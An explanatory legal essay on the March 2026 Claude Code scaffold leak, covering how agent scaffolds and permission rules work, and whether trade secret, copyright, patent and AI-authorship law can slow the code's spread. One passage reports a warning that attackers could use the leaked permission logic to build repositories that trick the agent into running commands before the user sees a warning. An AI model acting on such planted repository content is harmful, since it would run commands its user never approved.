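# Can legal protections contain the spread of leaked AI agent scaffolding?

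## What leaked in March 2026 and what containment means

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that lets the model use tools and carry out tasks. On 31 March 2026, the AI company Anthropic accidentally published the source code of the scaffold for its programming assistant, Claude Code. Other people copied the code within hours, and some began to rewrite it. Anthropic, which had kept the code secret, tried to have the copies removed but had trouble doing so. This matters beyond Claude Code because some plans for AI safety assume that developers and governments can keep dangerous AI code or trained models from spreading. US law matters most here because Anthropic and GitHub, the code-sharing site where many of the copies appeared, are both American companies. EU and UK law differ on some points.

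### One task, followed through a scaffold

"Harness" is the other common name for a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such programs, defines an agent as a model plus a harness and treats "harness" and "scaffold" as near-synonyms. Anthropic makes the same distinction between model and harness in its product glossary: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

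Suppose a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", an example from Anthropic's documentation. On its own, the model can only return text and has no access to the programmer's files, so the scaffold assembles and sends it a prompt containing standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools and the conversation so far. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same step in Codex, OpenAI's competing program, whose prompt also includes the current working folder and the folders the model may write to. The model then returns either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool. In this case, it requests a command, `npm test`, that runs the project's tests.

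Before running anything, the scaffold checks the request against permission rules. It checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match. An allow rule written `Bash(npm *)` would let this command run without asking the user. If a rule had denied the command, the scaffold would have sent the model a rejection message instead of a result, and the model would typically have tried another approach.

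The tests run, and three fail. The scaffold adds that output to the conversation and calls the model again. On the second turn, the model returns a request to read `auth.ts` and its test file. On the third, it edits `auth.ts` and reruns the tests, which now pass. Its fourth reply contains only text, and a reply without a tool request ends the loop. A bigger job can require dozens of tool calls, and the conversation may then exceed what the model can process at once. The scaffold therefore also has to summarise the older parts.

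The core of an agent scaffold is small. Barbaste and colleagues describe a working scaffold, Mini-SWE-Agent, with roughly 100 lines of code: a loop, a prompt template, one tool, a list of messages and two limits. Claude Code has half a million lines. They attribute most of the difference between a minimal scaffold and a commercial one to safety controls, error recovery, cost management and ways for users to extend the program.

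Ball's *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (2026) explains that model weights are the parameters inside a model that determine its responses. They come from training rather than being written line by line. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. A scaffold, by contrast, is ordinary program code plus instructions in English, and it does nothing useful until it connects to a model. Anthropic runs Claude on servers that it controls or contracts for, so it can refuse service to someone who runs a leaked copy of the scaffold. But a programmer who has Claude Code's source could change it to connect to another company's model. Bolin notes that Codex has a similar feature, which lets its user choose the address of the model it calls.

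### The leak

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which programmers install software packages. These packages normally contain only the finished program. Engineers write the source in a language such as TypeScript, with meaningful names and comments, and a build tool converts it into compact JavaScript that is hard for people to read. A source map is a file that links the two versions so that engineers can trace an error in the compact code to the original line. Ecma International's *ECMA-426*, the standard for the format, provides for a list of the original files' addresses and, optionally, their full text. A company that wants to keep its source secret therefore leaves the map out of what it ships.

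Version 2.1.88 of the Claude Code package included the source map, a 59.8-megabyte file according to VentureBeat (2026). By 4:23 a.m. US Eastern time, a researcher named Chaofan Shou had announced the find on X. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the code contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Within hours, other people had archived all of it in several places on GitHub, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). One post linking to the code had more than 29 million views by early the next day, according to Black Belt News Network. Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88, but by then this could do little to contain the code.

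Accounts differ on where the source text was stored. Some describe the source map alone as enough to reconstruct the code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage. The source map standard allows either arrangement, and in both versions people got the code from places Anthropic had left open, without breaking into anything.

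Anthropic called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, a report for Fortune, Nolan (2026) quotes Roy Paz, a security researcher who thought that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed them. If that is true, the safeguards failed to catch a 60-megabyte file, which may be no better for Anthropic if it has to show a court how carefully it kept its secret.

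An early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, Nolan reports, revealing how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic removed the software and took the public code down. Outsiders had also reverse-engineered the product before the second leak, according to Axios. Outsiders therefore already knew some of how Claude Code worked by March 2026, but the new leak revealed far more, including features Anthropic had built but not released and internal figures on how its models performed.

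The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model, and Anthropic said it included no sensitive customer data or credentials. News reports sometimes mention it together with a separate lapse that month, in which Anthropic left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a model called Mythos.

### What can spread, and what would count as containing it

Containment here means keeping code or weights from spreading beyond those allowed to hold them. In AI safety, the word can also mean confining a running model. Four things can spread after such a leak, and the law treats them differently.

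Direct copies are the leaked files themselves, unchanged or nearly so. A rewrite is new code that does what the leaked code does, often in another programming language. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that a Python rewrite called claw-code appeared within a very short time. Design ideas can spread without any code. *Harness Engineering* bases its account of Claude Code on what it calls a circulated source snapshot, and a reader can learn from it how many tools the program has and how it hands work to sub-agents without opening a leaked file. Ideas also spread without a leak. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted, word for word, Claude Code's vocabulary for hooks, the points in the loop where users can attach their own commands. Anthropic documents its hooks publicly. The fourth category is model weights, which did not leak in March 2026 but are the main concern of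 safety policies.

If containment means getting every copy back, it failed on the first morning. Few legal protections would pass that test. Laws against theft don't return every stolen car, but they still affect how many cars are stolen and how hard they are to sell. Four less demanding tests are more useful.

Delay is the time between a leak and when a given person can use the leaked material. It can be useful even if everyone gets the material eventually. VentureBeat warned that attackers could now study how Claude Code handles permissions and build code repositories that trick it into running commands before the user sees any warning. A few weeks' delay would have given Anthropic time to change that part of the program first. Delay also matters because software goes out of date. The leaked version, 2.1.88, is already old, since Anthropic's current glossary describes behaviour introduced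 in version 2.1.283.

Reach is how many people get the material and how easily a newcomer finds it. A copy near the top of GitHub's search results has much more reach than the same copy on an obscure server. Removing repositories from GitHub mainly affected reach, since it left files already on people's own machines untouched.

Cost is the money, labour, hardware and legal risk involved in obtaining and using the material. It is close to zero for a direct copy of a scaffold. A rewrite takes work, though much less now that AI can help, and large model weights need expensive hardware to run.

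Deterrence means keeping people away from the leaked code. A software company with large customers has money to lose in court and buyers who ask where its code came from. A hobbyist who posts under a pseudonym has less to fear, and a civil claim may have little effect on a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. How effective the law seems depends more on which recipients are considered than on anything else here. Anthropic's commercial concern is competitors, who are the easiest to deter. Safety policies are aimed at people who mean harm or are careless, so a legal tool can serve the commercial purpose quite well while doing almost nothing for safety.

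### The law in outline

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is not generally known, if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Copyright gives authors control over the copying of their works, but in the United States it requires a human author, which may leave code written by an AI unprotected. Section 512 of the US copyright statute lets a copyright owner send a website a takedown notice demanding that it remove infringing material. The rules on reverse engineering govern when a competitor may take apart a lawfully obtained product and use what it learns to build its own. Disputes over interfaces concern whether a developer may reuse the names and calls that programs use to communicate with someone else's software. The right over derivative works, such as translations, determines how far a copyright owner can object to a rewrite. Under criminal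 law, the state can prosecute people who break into computers, and under export controls it can restrict the transfer of some technologies abroad.

Copyright protects expression, not function. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation, however original they are, and the EU's 2009 Software Directive likewise leaves the ideas and principles behind a program free for others to use. For example, Claude Code's memory system, as VentureBeat describes it, keeps a short index of notes in the model's context at all times and fetches the longer notes only when needed. Anyone may build an agent that works this way, but copying Anthropic's TypeScript code requires the company's permission, if the code has a human author at all.

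It is much harder to say where expression stops and function begins. Ball overstates the case in writing that copyright ceases to apply once someone changes the order of operations, as a writer might reword a paragraph. A translation of a novel needs the author's consent even though it shares hardly a word with the original, and courts have extended the copyright in programs beyond the literal lines to some of their detailed structure. A programmer who rephrases a leaked file statement by statement is in a far weaker legal position than one who reads a description of what the program does and writes new code.

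A patent would avoid this difficulty, because it covers a method no matter who writes the code or in what language. Patents would in theory be the best protection against rewrites, but in practice they matter little to this leak. The Innovation Attorney (2026) points out in *The Claude Source Code Leak* that source code is not patentable and that Anthropic would have had to claim each of the scaffold's methods separately in an application. Applications take years, and US law bars a patent on an invention that became public more than one year before filing. If the leak counts as making these methods public, Anthropic has until the end of March 2027 to file on whatever this leak first revealed, and is already too late for anything revealed by the leak of February 2025. European patent law generally has no such grace period. Even a granted patent would leave the code in circulation for people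 to read, because it only restricts use of the method.

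## Trade secret protection after an accidental disclosure

Before the leak, secrecy was the main protection for Claude Code's source, and trade secret law gives such secrecy legal force. In some respects, it suits containment better than copyright does. It covers information in any form, so a programmer who rebuilds a secret method in Python uses the secret just as much as one who copies the TypeScript file. It also applies whether a human or an AI wrote the code. But the protection ends once the information is no longer secret.

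### What an owner has to prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Before then, civil claims were mostly brought under state law. *Saving Trade Secret Disclosures on the Internet Through Sequential Preservation* (Rowe, 2007) counted forty-four states that had adopted all or part of a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Congress took much of the 2016 act's wording from that model, so older state cases remain a useful guide.

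*§1839. Definitions* (2021) in the U.S. Code defines trade secrets to include all kinds of technical information, including programs and codes. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* lists limits on access to buildings and files, nondisclosure agreements for employees, and secure networks as typical measures. In Anthropic's case, the argument would be about how it releases software. The Innovation Attorney expects a court to see a second leak of the same kind, thirteen months after the first, as a systemic failure. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes*, a law firm's advice to companies after the leak, recommends checking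 each release for source maps before it ships. Anthropic had more reason than most companies to do this because it had already leaked code this way.

A company can take reasonable measures and still have an accident, though, so The Innovation Attorney goes too far in treating the accidental publication itself as a failure of reasonable measures. Under Rowe's approach, a court should first ask whether the owner guarded the information properly before the disclosure and then, separately, whether the disclosure ended the secret.

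The test of value depends on what competitors know. Before 2016, the federal definition, which then applied mainly to criminal cases, referred to information not generally known to "the public". Congress replaced "the public" with people who could obtain economic value from the information. A trade secret can therefore lose protection even if most people have never heard of it. In one of the Scientology cases described below, the plaintiff offered consumer surveys to show that its writings were not generally known, but the judge struck them out because they covered the general public rather than competitors. For Claude Code, the relevant people are developers of coding agents, who were also the most likely to read the leaked files on the first morning.

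The owner must then prove misappropriation. Acquiring a secret is unlawful only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy. Under the Act, reverse engineering, independent derivation and other lawful means are not improper, though reverse engineering raises separate copyright questions. Someone who installed version 2.1.88 from npm and opened the source map got the code without theft or deception, so having it did not by itself make that person liable.

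Disclosing or using a secret without consent is unlawful in more situations. It is unlawful for anyone who used improper means to get the secret, or who knew that it came through someone who had used such means or who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. It can also be unlawful for people who learned the secret by accident.

### The accident-or-mistake rule

Section 1839(5)(B)(iii) covers accidental disclosure. It bars a person from disclosing or using information if, "before a material change of the position of the person", he or she was aware, or had reason to be aware, that the information was a trade secret acquired "by accident or mistake". The owner does not have to show theft, a broken promise, or earlier dealings with the recipient.

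Suppose a chemical company emails a secret formula to the wrong customer, and the customer's manager sees at once what it is. Receiving and reading the email is not misappropriation under this rule, which covers only disclosure and use. But the manager may not forward the formula or manufacture from it. If the customer had innocently built a production line around the formula before anyone noticed the error, that would probably be a material change of position, and the rule would not apply.

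Some commentary on the Claude Code leak omits this rule. The Innovation Attorney writes that misappropriation requires either improper acquisition, or disclosure and use with knowledge of improper acquisition, and infers that Anthropic can do little against people who downloaded the code from npm. It later suggests that Anthropic's best claim would be against people who knowingly built competing products from an accidental leak. It presents this claim as a doubtful theory, though the Act already provides for something close to it. Venable's discussion of the Act also omits the rule.

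Older law may explain the omission. Rowe cites the Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* for the principle that an accidentally disclosed secret loses its protection. A federal appeals court repeated that principle in 1980. The Uniform Act's accident clause, which Congress copied in 2016, limits the principle when the recipient knows about the mistake.

People who used the leaked code would still have several defences. They could argue that they made no mistake, since they looked for the source map on purpose and the error was Anthropic's. Rowe noticed a similar ambiguity about whose mistake counts in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of state law. But if the rule excluded the owner's errors, it would rarely apply, because misdirected emails and lost papers are usually the fault of whoever sent or lost them.

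They could also argue that they had reverse engineered a product they lawfully obtained. But the Act's only mention of reverse engineering excludes it from improper means, and the accident rule doesn't require improper means. They would have to argue that someone who deliberately studies a product doesn't learn its contents by accident. This argument seems stronger to me for the ordinary compact code than for a file that Anthropic never meant to ship.

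People who obtained the code could also argue that nothing warned them it was secret. The Innovation Attorney points out that npm is a public channel and that the code came with no notice of confidentiality. But the rule also covers people who merely had reason to know, and an experienced programmer who finds readable, commented source in a product that normally ships without it can guess that it was released by accident.

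The best defence is that the information was no longer a trade secret. The rule forbids disclosing or using a trade secret, so it applies only until competitors generally know the information. That may take years after a misdirected email, but only hours after a release on npm.

### When publication ends a secret

The RC4 cipher is an early example of a secret lost through online publication. Ron Rivest designed this method of encrypting data in 1987 for RSA Data Security, which licensed it to software makers and kept its workings secret. In September 1994, someone anonymously posted source code for it to the Cypherpunks mailing list, and the code soon reached a public newsgroup. People with licensed software confirmed that the posted version produced the same output. RSA objected but had no practical way to make the cipher secret again. It takes only a few dozen lines of code, and programmers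 wrote their own versions, often calling them "ARCFOUR" because RSA claimed the name RC4 as a trademark.

The problem reached the courts the next year, when the Religious Technology Center, which protects the Church of Scientology's confidential course materials, sued former members who had posted some of them online. One former member, Dennis Erlich, said that other people had anonymously posted eight of the documents before he did. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Com* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the earlier postings had probably ended the documents' secrecy, because more than 25 million people could have read them and the Church's potential competitors were likely to look where they were posted. The court held this even though the first posters had probably obtained the documents improperly. Erlich could rely on these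 earlier postings, but not on his own, to show that the documents were no longer secret.

The judge was "troubled" that an anonymous user could destroy valuable rights in this way, but he refused the injunction on the trade secret claim. He granted one on the copyright claim, as copyright doesn't end when a work becomes public. Anthropic is in a similar position, which is one reason it turned to copyright after the leak.

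Two months later, in *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia went further. Arnaldo Lerma had posted Scientology documents on 31 July and 1 August, and the court ordered him to stop on 11 August. The documents had also been in an open court file for 28 months, although Church members had been signing the file out and holding it all day to keep others from reading it. The judge wrote that a secret posted on the internet is "effectively part of the public domain, impossible to retrieve". She added that the original poster might be liable, but that someone who merely downloaded the material could not be. That last statement is weak authority on the Claude Code leak because the judge was applying her understanding of Virginia law, two decades before the federal Act, and did not discuss the accident-or-mistake rule.

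The courts also did not settle on a rule that every posting ends a secret. Rowe reports that the *Netcom* judge retreated from his earlier position in 1997, saying that a court must look at the circumstances of the posting and weigh the interests of the owner, competitors and innocent third parties. This time he granted a preliminary injunction on the trade secret claim.

The litigation over DeCSS shows in more detail how a trade secret can be lost. Film companies encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS, and makers of DVD players had to promise to keep its keys and methods confidential. In October 1999, a program called DeCSS that could decrypt the discs appeared online. Its author was reportedly Jon Johansen, a Norwegian who had reverse-engineered a licensed player. Andrew Bunner, like many others, posted the program on his website, saying he wanted Linux users to be able to play DVDs.

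The industry's lawyers sent 66 removal demands in November, and about 25 of the sites came down. When the DVD Copy Control Association sued on 27 December, nearly twelve weeks after DeCSS first appeared, it told the court that at least 118 web pages in eleven states and eleven countries had displayed or linked to the program, and that about 93 still did. The lawsuit made the spread worse, because programmers responded by handing out disks at the courthouse, printing parts of the code on T-shirts and holding contests for ideas on how to distribute it.

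A trial judge ordered Bunner and the other defendants to stop publishing DeCSS. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that such an order did not violate free speech, but it assumed for the sake of argument that CSS was still a secret and sent the case back to a lower court to check. In *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal found no evidence that CSS had still been secret when Bunner posted DeCSS, and cancelled the order. The judges said that online publication does not end a secret if it is "sufficiently obscure or transient" that competitors do not generally learn of it, but that the publication of DeCSS had been neither obscure nor transient.

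The association had argued that Bunner should be liable anyway if he knew that the program came from wrongdoing. The judges replied that almost everyone knows about the wrongdoing in a well-publicised case, so the general public could become liable just for passing the information on. The same reasoning would probably defeat most uses of the accident-or-mistake rule against people who found Claude Code's source through the news. Reports of Anthropic's mistake gave them the knowledge the rule requires, but also helped make the code generally known. The 2004 decision isn't conclusive, since it concerned a preliminary order under state law and a different part of the definition of misappropriation.

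Trade secret protection can survive a leak that fewer people notice. Rowe describes the 2005 prosecution of a man who had offered Microsoft source code for sale online. The court held that information can remain a secret after a temporary or accidental release if it has not become generally known, and it treated his sale of the code as a sign that it still had value. By contrast, anyone who followed a link could get Claude Code's source for free.

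Rowe proposes that courts consider how long the information was online, how quickly the owner acted, how widely the information spread, and whether the recipient had reason to know it was secret. She suggests 24 to 48 hours as a rough limit on both the exposure and the owner's response. Anthropic acted quickly enough, and most recipients knew what they had. But within hours the entire scaffold had reached the people best able to use it, and Rowe expects very few secrets to survive her test. A 2001 Nevada statute is more generous to owners. Under it, a secret published online remains a secret if the owner obtains an injunction to remove it within a reasonable time. Rowe considers that law poorly grounded, and it can't erase what people elsewhere have already learned from the material.

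### Three people with the same code

A developer downloads version 2.1.88 in the first hour, finds the source map and realises what it is. She may read it, but if she posts the whole archive while only a handful of people have it, Anthropic's claim against her is about as strong as it could be against any stranger, because the material is still secret and she has reason to know that Anthropic published it by mistake. Under the reasoning in *Netcom*, she could not use the publicity from her own post as a defence. She could still dispute whether the rule covers a file that she found on purpose in a public package. Even if Anthropic won, it might collect little from an individual, and the copies would remain.

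If a competitor's engineers read the code the next day, after Anthropic had called the release a human error, the competitor would have the knowledge that the accident rule requires. It would not yet have built anything, so it could not claim an innocent change of position. But copies were public and easy to find by then, and a court that followed the 2004 *Bunner* decision would probably find that the code was no longer a secret. The competitor's lawyers may still tell the engineers to stay away from the code, because a lawsuit could expose the company's internal messages and arguing over exactly when the secret ended would be expensive.

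A newcomer finds a copy three months later, at the end of June 2026. He knows about the mistake too, since every account of the leak mentions it. Anthropic has almost no trade secret claim against him, whatever he does with the information, because it is no longer secret. He may still infringe copyright if he copies the code.

Trade secret law is therefore strongest against the first few recipients, whom the owner will have trouble identifying in time, and does almost nothing about the many more people who obtain the scaffolding later.

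### What the owner can still ask for

A leak ends trade secret protection only for what it reveals. The package did not contain Anthropic's model weights or any code that its engineers wrote afterwards, so both can remain secret. The *Netcom* judge also noted that publishing fragments of the Church's courses did not necessarily destroy the value of the complete courses as secrets. This helps Anthropic little with version 2.1.88, which exposed the whole scaffold at once. Even a file that nobody has discussed is not safe, because any competitor can open it.

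An owner who relies on the remaining secrets must also identify them exactly. The Church lost its 1995 request partly because it had not defined its secrets, and Venable warns that courts increasingly require a precise definition early in a case.

Even after a trade secret becomes public, a court can sometimes issue a head-start injunction, which takes away the advantage someone gained by misusing the secret earlier. Suppose a competitor would have needed six months to work out a feature by lawful reverse engineering, but launched it after one month by misusing the secret. A judge could bar the feature for the remaining five months. The 2004 *Bunner* judges quoted the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a summary of state law. The *Restatement* supports such orders, but says that an injunction against using public information is ordinarily inappropriate if the defendant has no unfair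 advantage left.

A court order delaying a company's use of leaked code would be difficult to apply to Claude Code. Anthropic would need to show that a particular company misused the code while it was still secret, and then estimate how long lawful development would have taken. Every other company would be free to use the same information. At best, the order would delay one company for a few months.

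Money may be easier to obtain. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, a court can award the owner's losses and the defendant's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it, so Anthropic has until the end of March 2029 to sue over anything it learned of on the first day. The Act also covers conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if part of the offence took place in the United States. A foreign developer who downloaded a copy from a foreign server may fall outside it.

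The Act's most drastic remedy is ex parte seizure, in which federal officers take property without warning the person who holds it. A judge may order this only in extraordinary circumstances. The secret's owner must show, among other things, that the person actually has the secret, would evade an ordinary order, and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The court must hold a hearing within seven days, and the owner must put up security in case the seizure is wrongful. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment* (2021) advises applicants to stress any computer skills that would help the defendant hide or quickly spread the material.

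Seizure is also unavailable against most people who received the Claude Code leak. The owner must show that the person misappropriated the secret by improper means or conspired to do so, and an accidental recipient did neither. Seizure makes more sense against an employee who has copied files to a laptop but not yet shared them. In *Lerma*, a court authorised marshals to seize Lerma's computer and disks under an earlier procedure, but the documents had been online since the start of the month and *The Washington Post* downloaded a copy.

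Owners usually have more success against the person who leaked the secret than against strangers. An employee who deliberately publishes source code breaks a duty of confidence and remains liable for damages even after the code is no longer secret. Venable recommends pursuing that person where appropriate, citing Twitter, which in 2023 asked a court to help identify whoever had posted its source code on GitHub. After an accident like Anthropic's, there is no such defendant. The company could discipline an employee for a packaging error, but that would not recover any copies.

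### Why xAI lost to OpenAI

A dispute between two other AI companies shows that trade secret claims can also fail when the information has not become public. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI employees and encouraging them to take confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that the complaint identified no misconduct by OpenAI and pointed instead to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time.

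The revised complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. Judge Lin dismissed it permanently on 15 June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about Grok, xAI's chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises the ruling as saying that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

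xAI failed because it could not plausibly connect OpenAI to a knowing acquisition or use of xAI's information. The decision did not depend on whether that information was secret. Anthropic would have less trouble showing that a competitor knew about the leak, which was widely reported, but it would still need evidence that the competitor used the code. Similar features would not be enough, since the competitor could have developed them independently or learned about them from Anthropic's documentation.

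### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU adopted its Trade Secrets Directive in June 2016, a month after the American Act. ACC Docket's *Preparing for Life Under the New US and European Trade Secret Laws*, a guide for company lawyers, describes the two as similar, and their definitions of a trade secret nearly match. The Directive likewise requires reasonable steps to protect the information, and whether information is secret depends on what people who normally deal with that kind of information know. The Directive also expressly allows people to study and take apart a product on public sale.

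The Directive has no separate rule on accidents. It makes a recipient liable for using a secret if the recipient knew, or should have known, that it came from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. When the owner publishes its own secret by mistake, nobody earlier in the chain has acted unlawfully, so Anthropic would have to argue that taking the code was itself contrary to "honest commercial practices". National courts would have to apply that general standard to a download from a public registry. An American owner has a clearer claim on this point, at least during the short time before the code stops being secret. The Directive also provides something like a head-start injunction, because a time-limited order must last long enough to remove the commercial advantage the infringer gained.

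The UK put the Directive into national law in 2018 and kept the rules after leaving the EU. English judges also apply an older law of confidence, which covers accidents more directly. In the *Spycatcher* case of 1988, about the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer, Lord Goff gave the example of an obviously confidential document that an electric fan blows out of a window into a crowded street. A passer-by who picks it up must keep it confidential. That duty also ends once the information is public. The book was already on sale abroad, so the House of Lords refused to stop newspapers from reporting on it. But *The Sunday Times* had to hand over its profits from extracts it had printed shortly before the book's American publication.

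## Who owns copyright in code that an AI wrote

Anthropic can still use copyright against people who copy Claude Code, but it is less clear how much of the code anyone can own. US copyright law requires a human author, and Anthropic's own AI reportedly wrote most of the code. Anthropic does own whatever its engineers write at work, because the law treats the employer as its author.

### What Thaler decided

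Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture produced by his AI system, the Creativity Machine. His application named the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, and said the machine had created the picture autonomously. The US Copyright Office refused to register it, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

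The judges held that a human being must be the author "in the first instance". The Copyright Act does not define "author", but its rules on how long copyright lasts, who inherits it and how an owner signs it over make sense only for people. Thaler also argued that he should count as the author because he was the machine's employer. The court answered that an employer can take over authorship only if the original author was human. Anthropic therefore can't claim copyright in Claude's output by treating Claude as an employee.

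Thaler later argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he had not raised this with the Copyright Office in time, and the judges did not consider it. They also did not decide how much an AI can contribute before its user stops being the author, but said that a person can own copyright in work made with AI's help. In January 2026, the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the case raised no broader question about such works (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*). The Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal in March, the month of the leak. Evren, who writes a newsletter on the law of AI products, points out that this left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

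The Copyright Office has refused claims to AI-generated material even when the applicant named a human author. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it registered the author's text and her arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* expects the ruling to have little practical effect, since an applicant can name the AI's user as the author, but that is too optimistic given these refusals.

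### Prompts, edits and arrangement

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) explains how the Office treats work made partly by a person and partly by AI, though courts do not have to agree with it. In the Office's view, using AI as an aid does not affect a person's copyright. People can also own copyright in their creative changes to AI output, their creative selection and arrangement of it, and any of their own writing that remains recognisable in it. But the Office concluded that, with the technology available in January 2025, prompts alone did not give users enough control to make them authors.

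The report compares prompting an AI to commissioning a work. In 1989, a federal appeals court held that a company that had commissioned a program was not its author because it had supplied only ideas. Another court held that a man who had directed a printer in specific detail in preparing a set of maps was their author, because the printer had not changed the substance of his work.

Evren gives the example of an engineer who types "build a rate limiting module for the API". Claude Code plans the module, writes five files and goes through three versions, and the engineer runs the tests and accepts the result. That engineer resembles the software customer much more than the man with the maps. A long and exact prompt is harder to classify. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Copyright Office that someone whose detailed instructions shape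 the output should count as its author. Better models may not settle the question, since they follow detailed instructions more closely but also make more decisions without instructions.

Jason Allen is challenging the Office's position in federal court in Colorado. He made a picture with more than 600 Midjourney prompts and some editing in Photoshop. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Office refused registration after he would not exclude the parts Midjourney generated. The case was still undecided on 7 July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared.

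No court appears to have decided who owns code that an AI wrote. Evren knew of no such ruling in spring 2026, and *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) still treated the question as open at the end of October. In September, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on a different question about GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Programmers had complained that Copilot reproduced their code without attribution. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) reports that the court refused to broaden section 1202 of the copyright statute, which forbids removing details such as an author's name. *Nothing to Remove*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, describes the court as holding that Copilot creates new code rather than copies with those details removed, which does not settle whether the new code has an author.

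### How much of Claude Code the AI wrote

The usual figure for the AI-written share of Claude Code is 90 per cent. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes a report that "around 90% of Claude Code is written with Claude Code", without naming the speaker. *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026) also gives the number only as reported. Evren relies instead on a statement by Anthropic's lead engineer that AI had written all of his own recent contributions. That statement covers one person's recent work, not the half a million lines that leaked. The 90 per cent figure is vague because code written "with" Claude Code could include files that an engineer planned closely and then rewrote.

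Such statements could still hurt Anthropic in court, where a defendant would quote them. Law professor Edward Lee discusses the problem in *Have businesses, AI engineers finally stopped boasting about their 100% vibe coded* (2026), a post on his blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. "Vibe coding" means telling an AI in ordinary language what a program should do and letting it write the code. Under the Copyright Office's approach, a company that boasts of making a program entirely this way is close to admitting that it has no copyright in the code.

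Lawyers disagree about how much copyright protection AI-written code has. Venable tells companies that copyright does not protect source code that an AI largely wrote. Freire argues that code that is 90 per cent AI-written can still have some protection, because the engineers' editing, selection and arrangement can qualify. Venable also accepts that editing and selection may count, so the two views are closer than they seem.

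The main dispute is whether directing an AI is enough to make someone an author. Lee's essay *Vibe Coding Authorship* argues that people become authors when they make original choices about a program's modules or architecture, even if they make them through prompts. The Copyright Office would probably regard many of those choices as instructions. Some architecture is also a method of operation, which copyright doesn't protect no matter who designed it. The Office's view seems stronger for single files that an engineer accepted unchanged, while Lee's seems stronger for the program as a whole.

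Guadamuz, who teaches law, makes a practical objection to the strict view. Google reported this year that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman put his company's share at about 80 per cent. If nobody owns that code, a very profitable industry has lost much of its legal basis, and Guadamuz thinks the law must adapt unless existing rules already solve the problem. Judges may feel this pressure, but the D.C. Circuit said that such policy arguments were for Congress and the Copyright Office, and the Office saw no case for new protection.

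### A scaffold of 100 files

Suppose a company's scaffold has 100 files. Engineers wrote 10 by hand, including the permission rules and the system prompt. An AI drafted 30 that engineers then reworked, and it wrote the other 60, which engineers accepted once the tests passed. Engineers also decided how to divide the program into modules.

As with any other software, the company owns the expression in the 10 hand-written files but not the functions they perform. The system prompt may be the easiest part to protect, because a writer has more choices in English prose than in code.

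In the 30 reworked files, the company owns only what its engineers changed, and only where the changes were creative. An engineer who reorganised a file and rewrote its error handling has probably added something a court would protect. Correcting a typo or renaming a variable would not be enough. The company would need records showing who wrote which lines, so Evren advises programmers to keep their prompt logs and write detailed notes on each change. Evren adds that copyright may also cover the notes and design documents, but that would not stop anyone from copying the code.

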